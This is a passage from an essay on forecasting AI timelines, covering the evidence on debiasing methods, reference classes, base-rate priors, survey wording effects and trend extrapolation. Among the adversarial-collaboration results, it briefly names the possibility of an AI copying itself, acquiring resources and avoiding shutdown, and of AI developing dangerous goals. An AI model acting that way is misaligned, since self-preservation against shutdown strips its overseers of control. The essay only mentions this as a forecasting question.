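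Erdil expects much larger changes than Narayanan and Kapoor do, but later than the AI 2027 forecasters. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), Erdil argued that AI had advanced fastest at reasoning, which people find hard, while it still lacked abilities people take for granted, such as pursuing a goal sensibly over a long period. On this view, automating AI research will require many of those abilities and large experiments, as well as skill at programming and mathematics. Erdil still gives a one in five chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, so the disagreement with the AI 2027 forecasters is about probabilities. Erdil's view is much closer to Kokotajlo's than to that of someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000.

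### Forecasts of doom and design documents

In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026), a computer scientist, objects to the whole practice of forecasting catastrophe with numbers. Recht compares today's AI forecasters with Paul Ehrlich, whose book *The Population Bomb* predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s, and with *The Limits to Growth*, which supported similar fears with a computer simulation. Recht argues that charts and simulations made these fears seem objective, as they now do for AI, and gave technical experts too much authority over decisions that depend on people's values.

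Ehrlich's forecast failed badly. *The Limits to Growth* is a less useful example because its main scenario put the collapse in the twenty-first century. World population was growing quickly when Ehrlich wrote, but he was wrong about what would follow. The comparison therefore counts more against extending recent AI progress to superintelligence than against METR's measurements of that progress, which could be correct even if the forecasts are wrong.

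Recht's other objection is that scenarios such as *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts". They describe what AI companies already plan to build, with trillions of dollars behind them, so a successful prediction may show only that the engineers carried out the plan. This is a good reason to give the forecasters less credit for foresight, but not to expect the predictions to fail, because a well-funded plan is more likely to succeed than a guess. Plans do fail, though, as the US Atomic Energy Commission's expectation of 1,000 reactors did. Recht also writes that exponential progress requires exponential resources, which is the main premise of the argument from a temporary surge.

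### Where the two sides expect different results

Both sides expect scores on checkable tasks to rise, so higher scores alone will not settle much. Other observations could separate them better:

| What to observe | If AI research is feeding on itself | If AI is a normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace in 2027 | Rises well above twice the old rate | Levels off or falls back |
| Other developers | Speed up as their own AI improves | Speed up only when they adopt new methods |
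| Judgement tasks and real office work | The gap with programming closes quickly | The gap remains for many years |
| A slowdown in computing | Methods keep improving quickly | Methods improve more slowly too |
| Profit and output across the economy | Rise sharply, perhaps after a delay | Rise gradually over decades |

The last row will probably take longest to resolve, and a few quiet years would be consistent with either column. We may get an earlier answer from the judgement tasks, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. People can also disagree most easily about whether an AI has succeeded at these tasks.

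### Fast progress and decisive moments

Rapid improvement in a technology, even when measured accurately, is not enough to show that a period is a turning point in world history. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell roughly a thousandfold between 2007 and 2011, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute. That transformed genetics and helped medicine, but few people would call those four years the most influential in human history.

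Unlike genome sequencing, AI might do the research that improves it, so METR's estimate of AI's contribution matters more than its estimate of the speed. Even so, a fast takeoff would not necessarily settle the long-run future. Governments might keep control of the resulting systems and change how they use them many times. The people who first built very capable AI might also fail to make their values last. METR's measurements cover software tasks and benchmark scores, so they are not evidence about either possibility.

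A turning point could also come without a fast takeoff. If AI improved slowly but societies gave it more authority every decade, the rules they chose along the way could last for centuries. A forecaster who waited for a break in METR's trend would miss this kind of turning point.

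## Which debiasing methods improve forecasts in tests?

Psychologists have tested several ways of correcting judgement, which forecasters could try if they suspect that they overweight the present. Most of these tests used puzzles, questionnaires or a single decision. Only a few checked whether the methods made people's probability forecasts more accurate.

### An hour of training

The Good Judgment Project, a team of university researchers, ran the largest test of this kind. It competed in a 2011–2015 forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Thousands of volunteers estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office before 2012.

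*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years of the tournament. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned 1,593 people to nine groups, which differed in training and in how much contact forecasters had with one another. Some people had no training, while others spent about 45 minutes on a probability module with instructions to look for similar past cases, average several estimates and beware of overconfidence.

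Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 because it adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". During the middle two weeks that a question was open, people who worked alone scored 0.40 without training and 0.36 with it in the first year, and 0.39 and 0.36 in the second.

The project continued the comparison for four years. The table covers people who worked alone and answered more than 30 questions in a year:

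| Tournament year | Untrained forecasters | Trained forecasters | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | 119 | 10 percent |
| 2 | 194 | 205 | 12 percent |
| 3 | 116 | 97 | 6 percent |
| 4 | 102 | 131 | 7 percent |

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, a review of forecasting advice from Open Philanthropy, calls the four-year study by Chang and colleagues (2016) especially compelling. The team found that an hour of training improved accuracy by about a tenth every year, which is a lot for so little training. The yearly results were not independent replications, because the same researchers designed and tested the training and returning forecasters stayed in the same group. The study also left out people who answered fewer than 30 questions, which could distort the comparison because trained people answered fewer questions in the first year. But Mellers and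 colleagues included people who answered fewer questions and still found that training helped.

Training can make a forecast worse when something unusual happens. In one test, forecasters estimated the probability that a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, roughly how often such clashes had happened in earlier four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, and the question resolved as "yes". Trained teams scored 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. A method that lowers the probability of rare events will usually improve scores a little and occasionally make them much worse, so one question cannot show that the training was bad advice.

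### Did training reduce bias?

The team had designed the training to reduce biases. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) tested whether it did by dividing forecasting error into three parts in *Bias, Information, Noise*. They illustrate the parts with an example in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who knows nothing else should say 25 percent.

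- **Bias.** A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time says 36 percent, which is too high on average.
- **Information.** A forecaster who sees the first toss says 50 percent after heads and 0 after tails. These forecasts vary, but they vary with the outcome.
- **Noise.** A forecaster who sees an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, also says 50 percent or 0. These forecasts vary just as much, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome.

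For real events, let *Z*\* be the sum of all the evidence, past and future, that bears on an event, which happens if *Z*\* is above zero. Let *Z* be a forecaster's reading of that evidence. Then

bias = E(*Z*) − E(*Z*\*),

information = Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*),

noise = Var(*Z*) − Cov(*Z*, *Z*\*).

Var measures how much a quantity varies, and Cov measures how much two quantities vary together. The model can estimate bias and noise from many forecasts of many events, though nobody can separate the two in a single forecast.

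Satopää and colleagues reworded the tournament questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo. Bias in their analysis is therefore a tendency to expect too much or too little change, which makes this unusually direct evidence about the error that critics attribute to AI forecasters. The table shows how much each part contributed to better forecasts 30 days before the outcome, as a percentage of the comparison group's Brier score:

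| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against untrained, working alone | 0.8 | 0.0 | 6.2 |
| Trained against untrained, in teams | 0.9 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Teams against individuals, both trained | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0 | 8.1 | 23.5 |

Training made people's forecasts less erratic but left their bias almost unchanged. The model's estimates imply that untrained people working alone assigned change an average probability of about 38 percent, when it happened about 19 percent of the time. Trained people assigned it about 37 percent. Superforecasters, chosen from the top 2 percent of the previous year's forecasters, assigned it about 21 percent, when it happened about 20 percent of the time.

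Working in a team reduced bias more than training did, perhaps because the project told team members to question one another's reasoning. The superforecasters also worked in teams, but the project had selected them for their accuracy, so their results do not show how working in such teams would affect other forecasters.

The model may also count some bias as noise, because it estimates one average bias for each group across all members and questions. If half the group always expected too much change and the other half too little, the model would estimate no bias and a lot of noise. Training that corrected both halves would then appear to have reduced only noise. The training may therefore have corrected somewhat more bias than the model shows, but the average trained forecaster still expected far too much change.

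### What averaging cancels and what it leaves

Averaging many people's forecasts is the easiest way to reduce noise. Independent errors tend to cancel out, but averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares.

Suppose the evidence justifies a 30 percent probability of AGI by 2035. Four forecasters each add 20 percentage points because they overweight the present, and each also makes an error of their own:

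| Forecaster | Justified probability | Shared error | Own error | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | +20 | +15 | 65 |
| B | 30 | +20 | +5 | 55 |
| C | 30 | +20 | −5 | 45 |
| D | 30 | +20 | −15 | 35 |

The average forecast is 50 percent. Averaging cancelled the forecasters' individual errors but left the shared error of 20 points. Forecaster D is closer to the justified figure than the average is, because D's individual error happened to offset the shared one.

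Private errors rarely cancel exactly. If the shared error is *b* and the private errors are independent, with an average of zero and a variance of *v*, the expected squared error of an average of *n* forecasts is

*b*² + *v*/*n*.

In the example, *b*² is 400 and *v* is 125. The expected squared error is 525 for one forecaster, 431 for an average of four, and 401 for an average of 100. Adding more forecasters can't bring it below 400. A large survey of AI researchers can therefore give a very stable median that is still off by the full amount of any bias they share.

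The tournament data fit this pattern. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) applied the same analysis to combined forecasts. Averaging untrained people's probabilities lowered their Brier score by about 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. Less noise lowered the score by 0.07, while greater bias and lost information raised it by 0.02. Enlarging the group from 5 people to 75 brought little further improvement.

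Averaging can add bias because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 100 percent. When the right answer is 2 percent, a forecaster can be too low by only 2 points but too high by 98, so random errors pull the average up. To avoid this, the researchers converted each probability to a position on the normal curve, averaged the positions and converted the result back. For forecasts of 1 and 40 percent, the plain average is 20.5 percent and this "probit" average is about 10 percent. In the tournament, the probit average removed noise and left the group's original bias roughly unchanged.

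Some methods then push the average forecast towards 0 or 1. Suppose two people both start at 50 percent, and each sees a different piece of evidence that justifies 70. Each piece gives odds of 7 to 3, so someone who had seen both would have odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 percent, and the average of 70 percent is too cautious. But if the two people have read the same report, 70 percent is already right.

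A method that pushed tournament forecasts away from 50 percent reduced bias, especially in forecasts made one or two months ahead. It helped because most of the changes being forecast did not happen and people had rated them too likely, so the push usually lowered the forecast. The same push would make forecasts worse if a shared bias had put the average on the wrong side of 50. It would raise a 60 percent average for AGI by 2035, even if forecasters had reached 60 only by overweighting the present.

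Researchers can instead use past questions to learn how far to adjust forecasts, and in which direction. This was the most effective way to remove bias in the tournament, though it sometimes fitted chance patterns in the longer-range forecasts. It also requires similar questions with known answers. A plain average of superforecasters' forecasts did about as well as more elaborate methods, except shortly before the outcome.

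### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) present a method for individuals in *Considering the opposite*. They suspected that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, and they ran two experiments with 150 participants.

In one experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. People in this situation usually find more faults in the study they disagree with and become more convinced of their original view. The researchers told some participants to be as objective as they could, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its result had been the opposite. The request for objectivity made little difference, but the specific question largely removed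 the bias. The specific instruction had a similar advantage in the other experiment, in which people chose questions to test an impression of someone's personality.

The method also reduces anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate too close to a number one has just heard. Car experts who valued a used car stayed too close to a suggested price, but the effect was weaker when they gave reasons why that price might be wrong.

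Neither result concerns probabilities. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff ran a closer test in 1980, asking people general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. People's confidence was more realistic when they first wrote down a reason their answer might be wrong, but not when they wrote down a reason supporting it. The questions were about established facts, though, so the experiment tested people's confidence in their memory and reasoning, not their forecasts.

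Considering alternatives can backfire when people try to list too many. Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker (2002) told participants how a nineteenth-century war had ended and asked them to list ways it could have ended differently. Those asked for ten became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely all along. They found it hard to think of ten and, in an example of the availability heuristic, seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few alternatives. A forecaster asked for ten ways their timeline could be wrong might likewise become surer of it if they could think of only four.

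### Debiasing games

IARPA also paid for computer games that train people to resist particular biases. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two of them in *Debiasing Decisions*. In the first, the player searches for a missing neighbour, making judgements along the way. After each level, the player gets an explanation of three biases, a score for each and practice problems. One of the biases is confirmation bias, which is looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The second game covers three others, including anchoring.

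The researchers randomly assigned people to play a game for about an hour or watch a half-hour video about the same biases. They measured bias with questionnaires before the training, immediately afterwards and again two or three months later:

| Training | Fall in bias immediately | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46 percent | 35 percent, after 8 weeks |
| First video | 19 percent | 20 percent, after 8 weeks |
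| Second game | 32 percent | 24 percent, after 12 weeks |
| Second video | 26 percent | 19 percent, after 12 weeks |

There was no untrained group, so some of each fall in bias might come from practice with the questionnaires. But practice cannot easily explain why the games reduced the biases more than the videos did, since both groups took the same tests. The videos were nevertheless better at teaching people to recognise and name the biases straight after training. Knowing about a bias is evidently different from resisting it, so a forecaster who can explain chronocentrism may be no less prone to it.

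Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the first game affected a decision that people did not connect with it. In class, 290 business students in Paris decided whether a racing team should compete despite a risk of engine failure. The case was modelled on the *Challenger* space shuttle launch. Students who compared two charts could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold.

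Among students who had not yet played the game, 72.2 percent chose to race, compared with 58.8 percent of those who had, so most of the trained students still made the wrong choice. The fall is 13 percentage points, or 19 percent, but the article gives it as 29 percent, which does not match its own figures.

Students scheduled their own game sessions, so who played before the class was not random. Keener or more careful students might have signed up for earlier sessions, and the trained group did score higher on a test of reflective thinking. The apparent benefit of training remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for those scores and for grades. It also remained among the 50 students who played within a day of the class, before or after, who should have been more alike. This is reasonable evidence, but the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and PsyPost's *Rewiring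 decision making the promising path to overcoming cognitive bias* points out that it comes from a single field experiment. Neither study measured the accuracy of forecasts.

### When imagining the future backfires

Planners often try to counter narrow thinking by imagining several futures in detail. This can worsen forecasts if a convincing story makes an event seem more likely, as Tversky and Kahneman suspected in 1973.

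In 1982 they tested the idea on professional forecasters at a conference. They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen, but the forecasters' typical estimate for it was about three times as high.

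Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory, which treats probabilities as judgements of descriptions of events, not of the events themselves. Let *s*(*A*) be the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for description *A*. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

*s*(*A*) / (*s*(*A*) + *s*(*B*)).

If someone replaces *A* with a list of the ways it could happen, *A*<sub>1</sub> and *A*<sub>2</sub>, more evidence usually comes to mind:

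*s*(*A*) ≤ *s*(*A*<sub>1</sub>) + *s*(*A*<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose the evidence for *A* has a strength of 2 and the evidence for *B* has a strength of 3, so *A* seems 40 percent likely. If people instead consider two ways *A* could happen, each with a strength of 1.5, *A* seems 50 percent likely without any new evidence. In a study by Tversky and Koehler, students put the share of deaths from natural causes at 58 percent. When students estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73 percent.

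The true value is above 90 percent, so the second figure was closer. Listing the possibilities helps when people have overlooked some of them and harms when their first estimate was already high enough. In forecasts of AI timelines, it can move estimates in either direction. Listing three routes to AGI by 2035 will probably raise the probability a forecaster gives it, while listing a chip shortage, a war and strict regulation will probably lower it.

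Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project, tried scenario exercises on political experts, as he describes in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Specialists on Canada and Japan imagined in detail how various futures might come about. They then raised their probabilities for so many of these futures that the total exceeded 100 percent. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more affected than those with one big theory, and their accuracy fell. They found it hard to dismiss any story because they could easily imagine how each might come true.

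Scenarios did less harm in the tournament. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues taught some participants to construct scenarios, and those participants forecast better than people with no training. But the training also warned them against predicting too much change and taught them that the probabilities of competing outcomes cannot add up to more than 100 percent. The improvement might have come from those instructions rather than the scenarios.

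The same problem affects premortems, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularized in 2007. Members of a team imagine that their plan has already failed and write down why. Klein cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 percent better at identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiment showed that people gave more reasons for an outcome when they treated it as certain, but it did not show that those reasons were correct.

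Klein and two colleagues tested premortems in 2010 with students who evaluated a plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered the students' confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses. Support theory predicts this drop whether the plan is good or bad. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students were overconfident, and the experiment could not show whether they were, because nobody carried out the plan.

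### Months, not decades

The tournament questions that Mellers and colleagues studied stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Satopää and colleagues used only questions open for 180 days or less. The forecasters saw their scores as questions closed, so they could learn from their mistakes within weeks, but someone who forecasts AGI for 2040 gets no such feedback.

Even within these short periods, the mix of errors changed with how far ahead the forecasts were made. Teams reduced bias more in forecasts made two months ahead than in those made a few days ahead, when sharing news helped more. If that continued over longer periods, reducing noise would remove a smaller share of the error in AI timelines than it did in the tournament, though two months is a very short period from which to extrapolate to 20 years.

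The direction of the bias might also differ over longer periods. The tournament's forecasters expected too much change within a few months. The status quo usually survives that long, but it often doesn't survive longer periods. If a change has a steady 19 percent chance of happening in any four months, it has a 96 percent chance of happening within five years. A forecaster who says 38 percent for the next four months and 80 percent for the next five years expects too much change in the short run and too little in the long run. Training this person to expect less change would improve the first forecast and worsen the second.

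## Do those methods carry over to forecasts of AI?

Forecasts of AI timelines take so long to score that forecasters can instead borrow methods from fields where long projects finish, or test methods on shorter-range questions about AI.

### Projects that finished late

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped to write a course on decision-making for Israeli schools. The team members' estimates of how long the work would take all fell between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40 percent had given up and the rest had needed seven to ten years. He had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team took eight years to finish the course.

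Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used the story in 1993 to contrast the inside view with the outside view. Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster collects a reference class of similar past cases, finds out how widely their results varied, and starts from that range before considering the details of the new case.

The best-known evidence for the method comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that estimates had not improved in 70 years. On average, rail projects cost 45 percent more than planned, bridges and tunnels 34 percent more, and roads 20 percent more.

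Flyvbjerg later helped the British government turn such records into standard corrections. Rail planners who want an even chance of staying within budget add 40 percent to their basic estimate, and those who want an 80 percent chance add 57 percent. The promoters of one Edinburgh tram line raised their basic estimate of £255 million to £320 million to be safe. The two corrections gave £357 million and £400 million. Edinburgh eventually opened a different route, shorter than planned, for £776 million, so even a good reference class can give too low a figure. But when Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke tested the method on completed projects in 2016, it predicted both cost and duration better than the usual techniques.

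Flyvbjerg thinks promoters often understate costs deliberately to win approval. The correction works whether they are lying or sincerely optimistic. That would be useful for AI forecasts, because a company that announces a near date for AGI might believe it or might want to attract investors.

### Which past cases resemble AGI?

A rail planner can look up hundreds of earlier railways, but AI forecasters have to choose among reference classes that only partly resemble AGI and lead to different forecasts. The AI pioneers' predictions suggest adding decades to any forecast date, while forecasts of test scores since 2020 suggest moving it earlier. A forecaster who dislikes the result from one class can usually find another class with a result they prefer.

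Todd offers a narrower class, the predictions people made about AI over the 18 months to October 2026. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. Superforecasters and the public expected too little progress. The right correction therefore depends on who made the forecast. Adding a standard delay to a superforecaster's date would have made it less accurate. Todd's figures come from short-range predictions, so they do not show that a company leader who expects AGI in five years should say five to 15.

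Many people who appeal to the outside view have no reference class. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists other things they may mean, including drawing analogies, extending a trend, deferring to experts, and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He recommends naming the particular method instead. The evidence from construction supports starting from a set of similar cases, not doubting AGI because it sounds like science fiction.

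*Taboo "Outside View"* opens with a remark that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff, so any attempt to understand one must use the outside view. Kokotajlo answers that this is backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He is right, but the inside view is also less reliable without past takeoffs, because nobody has checked a detailed model of a takeoff against a real one.

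His advice is useful for AI because methods called "the outside view" can give conflicting forecasts. MacAskill described the outside view as assuming both that the present resembles other times and that broad trends will continue. If METR's trend continues, AI will soon complete tasks that take people months, which would make the present very unlike other times. A forecaster who says "the outside view" here has not said which date it supports, which is a reason to abandon the term even if misuse alone is a weak one.

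### Counting the years without AGI

Laplace's rule of succession, which Toby Ord used to estimate the chance of extinction or value lock-in, seems to avoid the choice of a reference class. It needs only the number of past failures. If AGI has not arrived in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it will not arrive next year at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), the chance for the year after that at (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these together for *m* years, most of the terms cancel and leave (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). The chance that AGI does arrive within *m* years is therefore

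*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

AI became a field in 1956, at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without AGI by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI in the next ten is 10/81, or 12 percent. We could instead start counting in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest and researchers began turning to deep learning. That makes only 14 years without AGI, and the chance rises to 10/25, or 40 percent.

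Starting in 2012 assumes that the earlier failures are weak evidence about the current method. This may be correct, but people could have assumed the same about earlier methods. Someone who restarted the count in 1980, when expert systems were becoming popular, would have calculated in 1985 that AGI had a 63 percent chance of arriving by 1995. Restarting the count whenever a new method succeeds is one way of overweighting the present, because it always makes AGI look likely soon.

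The rule is also far too confident at the start. In 1956 it would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving within a year and a 91 percent chance within ten. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, keeps the basic idea but replaces the 50 percent with a judgement about how hard such projects usually are. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains the model as a series of yearly trials, each with the same unknown chance of success. If *f* is the chance given to the first year, the chance of AGI within the next *m* years becomes

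*m* / (1/*f* − 1 + *n* + *m*).

Laplace's rule is the case where *f* is 1/2. Davidson's preferred value for calendar years was about 1/300, with a range from 1/100 to 1/1,000, based partly on how often other ambitious research projects had succeeded. The table applies the formula to the ten years after 2026:

| Chance given to the first year | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
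| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6 percent | 8.1 percent |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6 percent | 3.1 percent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9 percent | 1.0 percent |

With Davidson's values, the starting date hardly matters, because a few dozen failures barely change the estimate for something that was never likely to succeed quickly. The result depends almost entirely on *f*, and the forecaster still has to pick a reference class to choose *f*.

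Counting calendar years also treats a year in the 1970s, when few people worked on AI, as equal to a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tried counting researchers' work and the computing used to develop AI, so that years of rapid growth would count for more. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. At the time, counting calendar years with an *f* of 1/300 gave about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Combining the different ways of counting gave about 8 percent, with a range of 1 to 18 percent for other plausible choices.

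These figures are starting points that leave out most of what people know about current AI systems. To get from 2.6 percent to even odds, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it will not. That ratio falls to about 7 for a forecaster who starts at 12 percent, and to 1.5 for one who starts at 40 percent. But the forecaster who starts at 40 percent has already used the success of deep learning to choose 2012, so using it again as evidence would count it twice.

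### The same researchers, different dates

Even forecasters with settled views give different dates depending on how they are asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers, which randomly divided respondents into two groups. One group named the years by which machines would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of outperforming people at every task. The other gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years.

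In the journal version, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), the first group's answers implied a 50 percent chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The groups were otherwise alike, so the wording must have caused most of the difference. Nobody knows which wording gives more accurate dates, and the published forecast of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The choice between tasks and occupations made an even bigger difference:

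| What the 2023 answers measured | Date with a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|
| All tasks, when respondents named years | 2040 |
| All tasks, both wordings combined | 2047 |
| All tasks, when respondents gave probabilities | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations pooled | 2073 |
| All occupations, both wordings combined | 2116 |

The pooled figure comes from the reanalysis by AI Impacts, which also combined the individual answers in a different way.

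Sarma and colleagues describe the 2116 date as requiring economic deployment as well as ability, but both survey questions told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption". Since occupations consist of tasks, machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close.

Grace and colleagues cannot fully explain the gap but suggest several causes. Some respondents may have thought about adoption despite being told not to, or imagined more physical work when they read about occupations. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about full automation, respondents also considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.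 Thinking of difficult cases may have made full automation seem further away, as support theory would predict.

The respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics as the last to be automated, but AI has since made some of its fastest progress in those fields. So thinking of these examples may have led them to give dates that were too late.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. The title of its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, suggests that researchers had come to expect advanced AI sooner, but readers can safely compare surveys only if the wording stays the same. A forecaster working alone can answer the question both ways and compare the dates. If they differ by 17 years, the forecaster's opinion is less settled than either date suggests.

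### When worried and unworried people talk

If AI forecasters overweight the present, people with a different outlook might be able to talk them out of it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to bring together the views of 22 people on opposite sides of the debate over AI risk. The worried group were specialists, and the sceptics were mostly superforecasters. The project followed up on the institute's 2022 tournament. For about eight weeks in April and May 2023, participants read each other's arguments, debated online and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

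Participants were estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25 percent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 percent to 0.12. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that a lack of information could not explain the disagreement, because if it did, so much exposure to opposing arguments would have moved people more. Participants might also have distrusted information from the other side.

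Both groups expected AI to surpass human abilities by 2100. They disagreed more about how soon this would happen, whether AI would develop dangerous goals and whether people would respond in time. Their forecasts for the next 1,000 years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, such as a major fall in population, and the worried group gave 40 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result, which suggests that part of the dispute is about timing.

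The project also looked for questions that would divide the groups before 2030. The data, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, record what each participant would believe after each possible answer. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even the answer to that question would, on average, narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

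The sceptics' low starting point helps to explain why. By Carlsmith's rule, if a "yes" would raise a sceptic's estimate fiftyfold, from 0.12 percent to 6 percent, the sceptic can give that "yes" at most a 2 percent chance.

This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, and its main question was about catastrophe, not when AGI would arrive. Nobody can yet say who should have changed their views more. Still, the study suggests that forecasters shouldn't count on debate to correct a shared bias, especially if they mostly talk with people who already agree with them.

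### Following the line

Forecasters can extend a measured trend instead of relying on their impressions of the latest model. Most evidence for this method comes from short-range forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, a rule that continued recent trends beat the typical participant. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel might also have benefited from such a rule. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports their median forecast that AI would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on the problems from one calendar quarter. The institute warned that later sets might be harder.

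Forecasts that extend a trend can also be too low. Todd's estimates for the end of 2026, for example, followed a trend line that included years of slower progress, and AI exceeded them. A line that started later would have been more accurate, but a forecaster who keeps choosing the latest and steepest part of a trend will overreact to temporary surges.

Even a steady trend gives a date only if the forecaster knows what level it has to reach. The table shows how long it would take to get from METR's 27-hour horizon of November 2026 to three longer ones, at the recent pace and at the pace since 2019:

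| Horizon needed, in human working time | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 9 months | 17 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 40 months |
| Ten years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 62 months |

The dates range from 2027 to early 2032, even though every row assumes a perfectly steady trend. None of these horizons is known to be enough to replace a company's programmers, let alone count as AGI.

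In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project therefore prefers to extend coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the forecasters extend the uplift minus 1. If AI now doubles programmers' speed and this excess doubles every six months, uplift will grow from 2 to 5 in a year. The forecasters are more confident about how much uplift would show that AI had taken over programming than about the time horizon AI would need to do so. But the AI Futures Project has also admitted that uplift is hard to measure. Its estimate for early 2025 was too high, because the group published it before METR found that AI tools had slowed programmers down. Forecasters have to choose between time horizon, which they can measure fairly well, and uplift, for which they have a clearer target.

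Researchers can also ask people to estimate the trend. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the progress needed to reach human level in their own areas had happened since they started work. Extending those rates gave a median of 19 more years, which is close to the 24 years for all tasks and far from the 93 for all occupations. This estimate depends on respondents knowing how much work is left.

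### Putting dates and probabilities on record

A published forecast can improve a forecaster's judgement only if someone scores it, and only if the scoring rewards honesty. The Brier score does this when the outcome arrives on a fixed date. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* but announces *x*. The expected score, where lower is better, is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*² = (*x* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

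The last term does not depend on *x*, so the forecaster does best by announcing *p*. Hoga and Lehmann showed that this no longer holds if early success brings an early reward. A scorer can avoid the problem by asking about AGI by 2030, 2035 and 2040 and scoring each forecast only after its date has passed.

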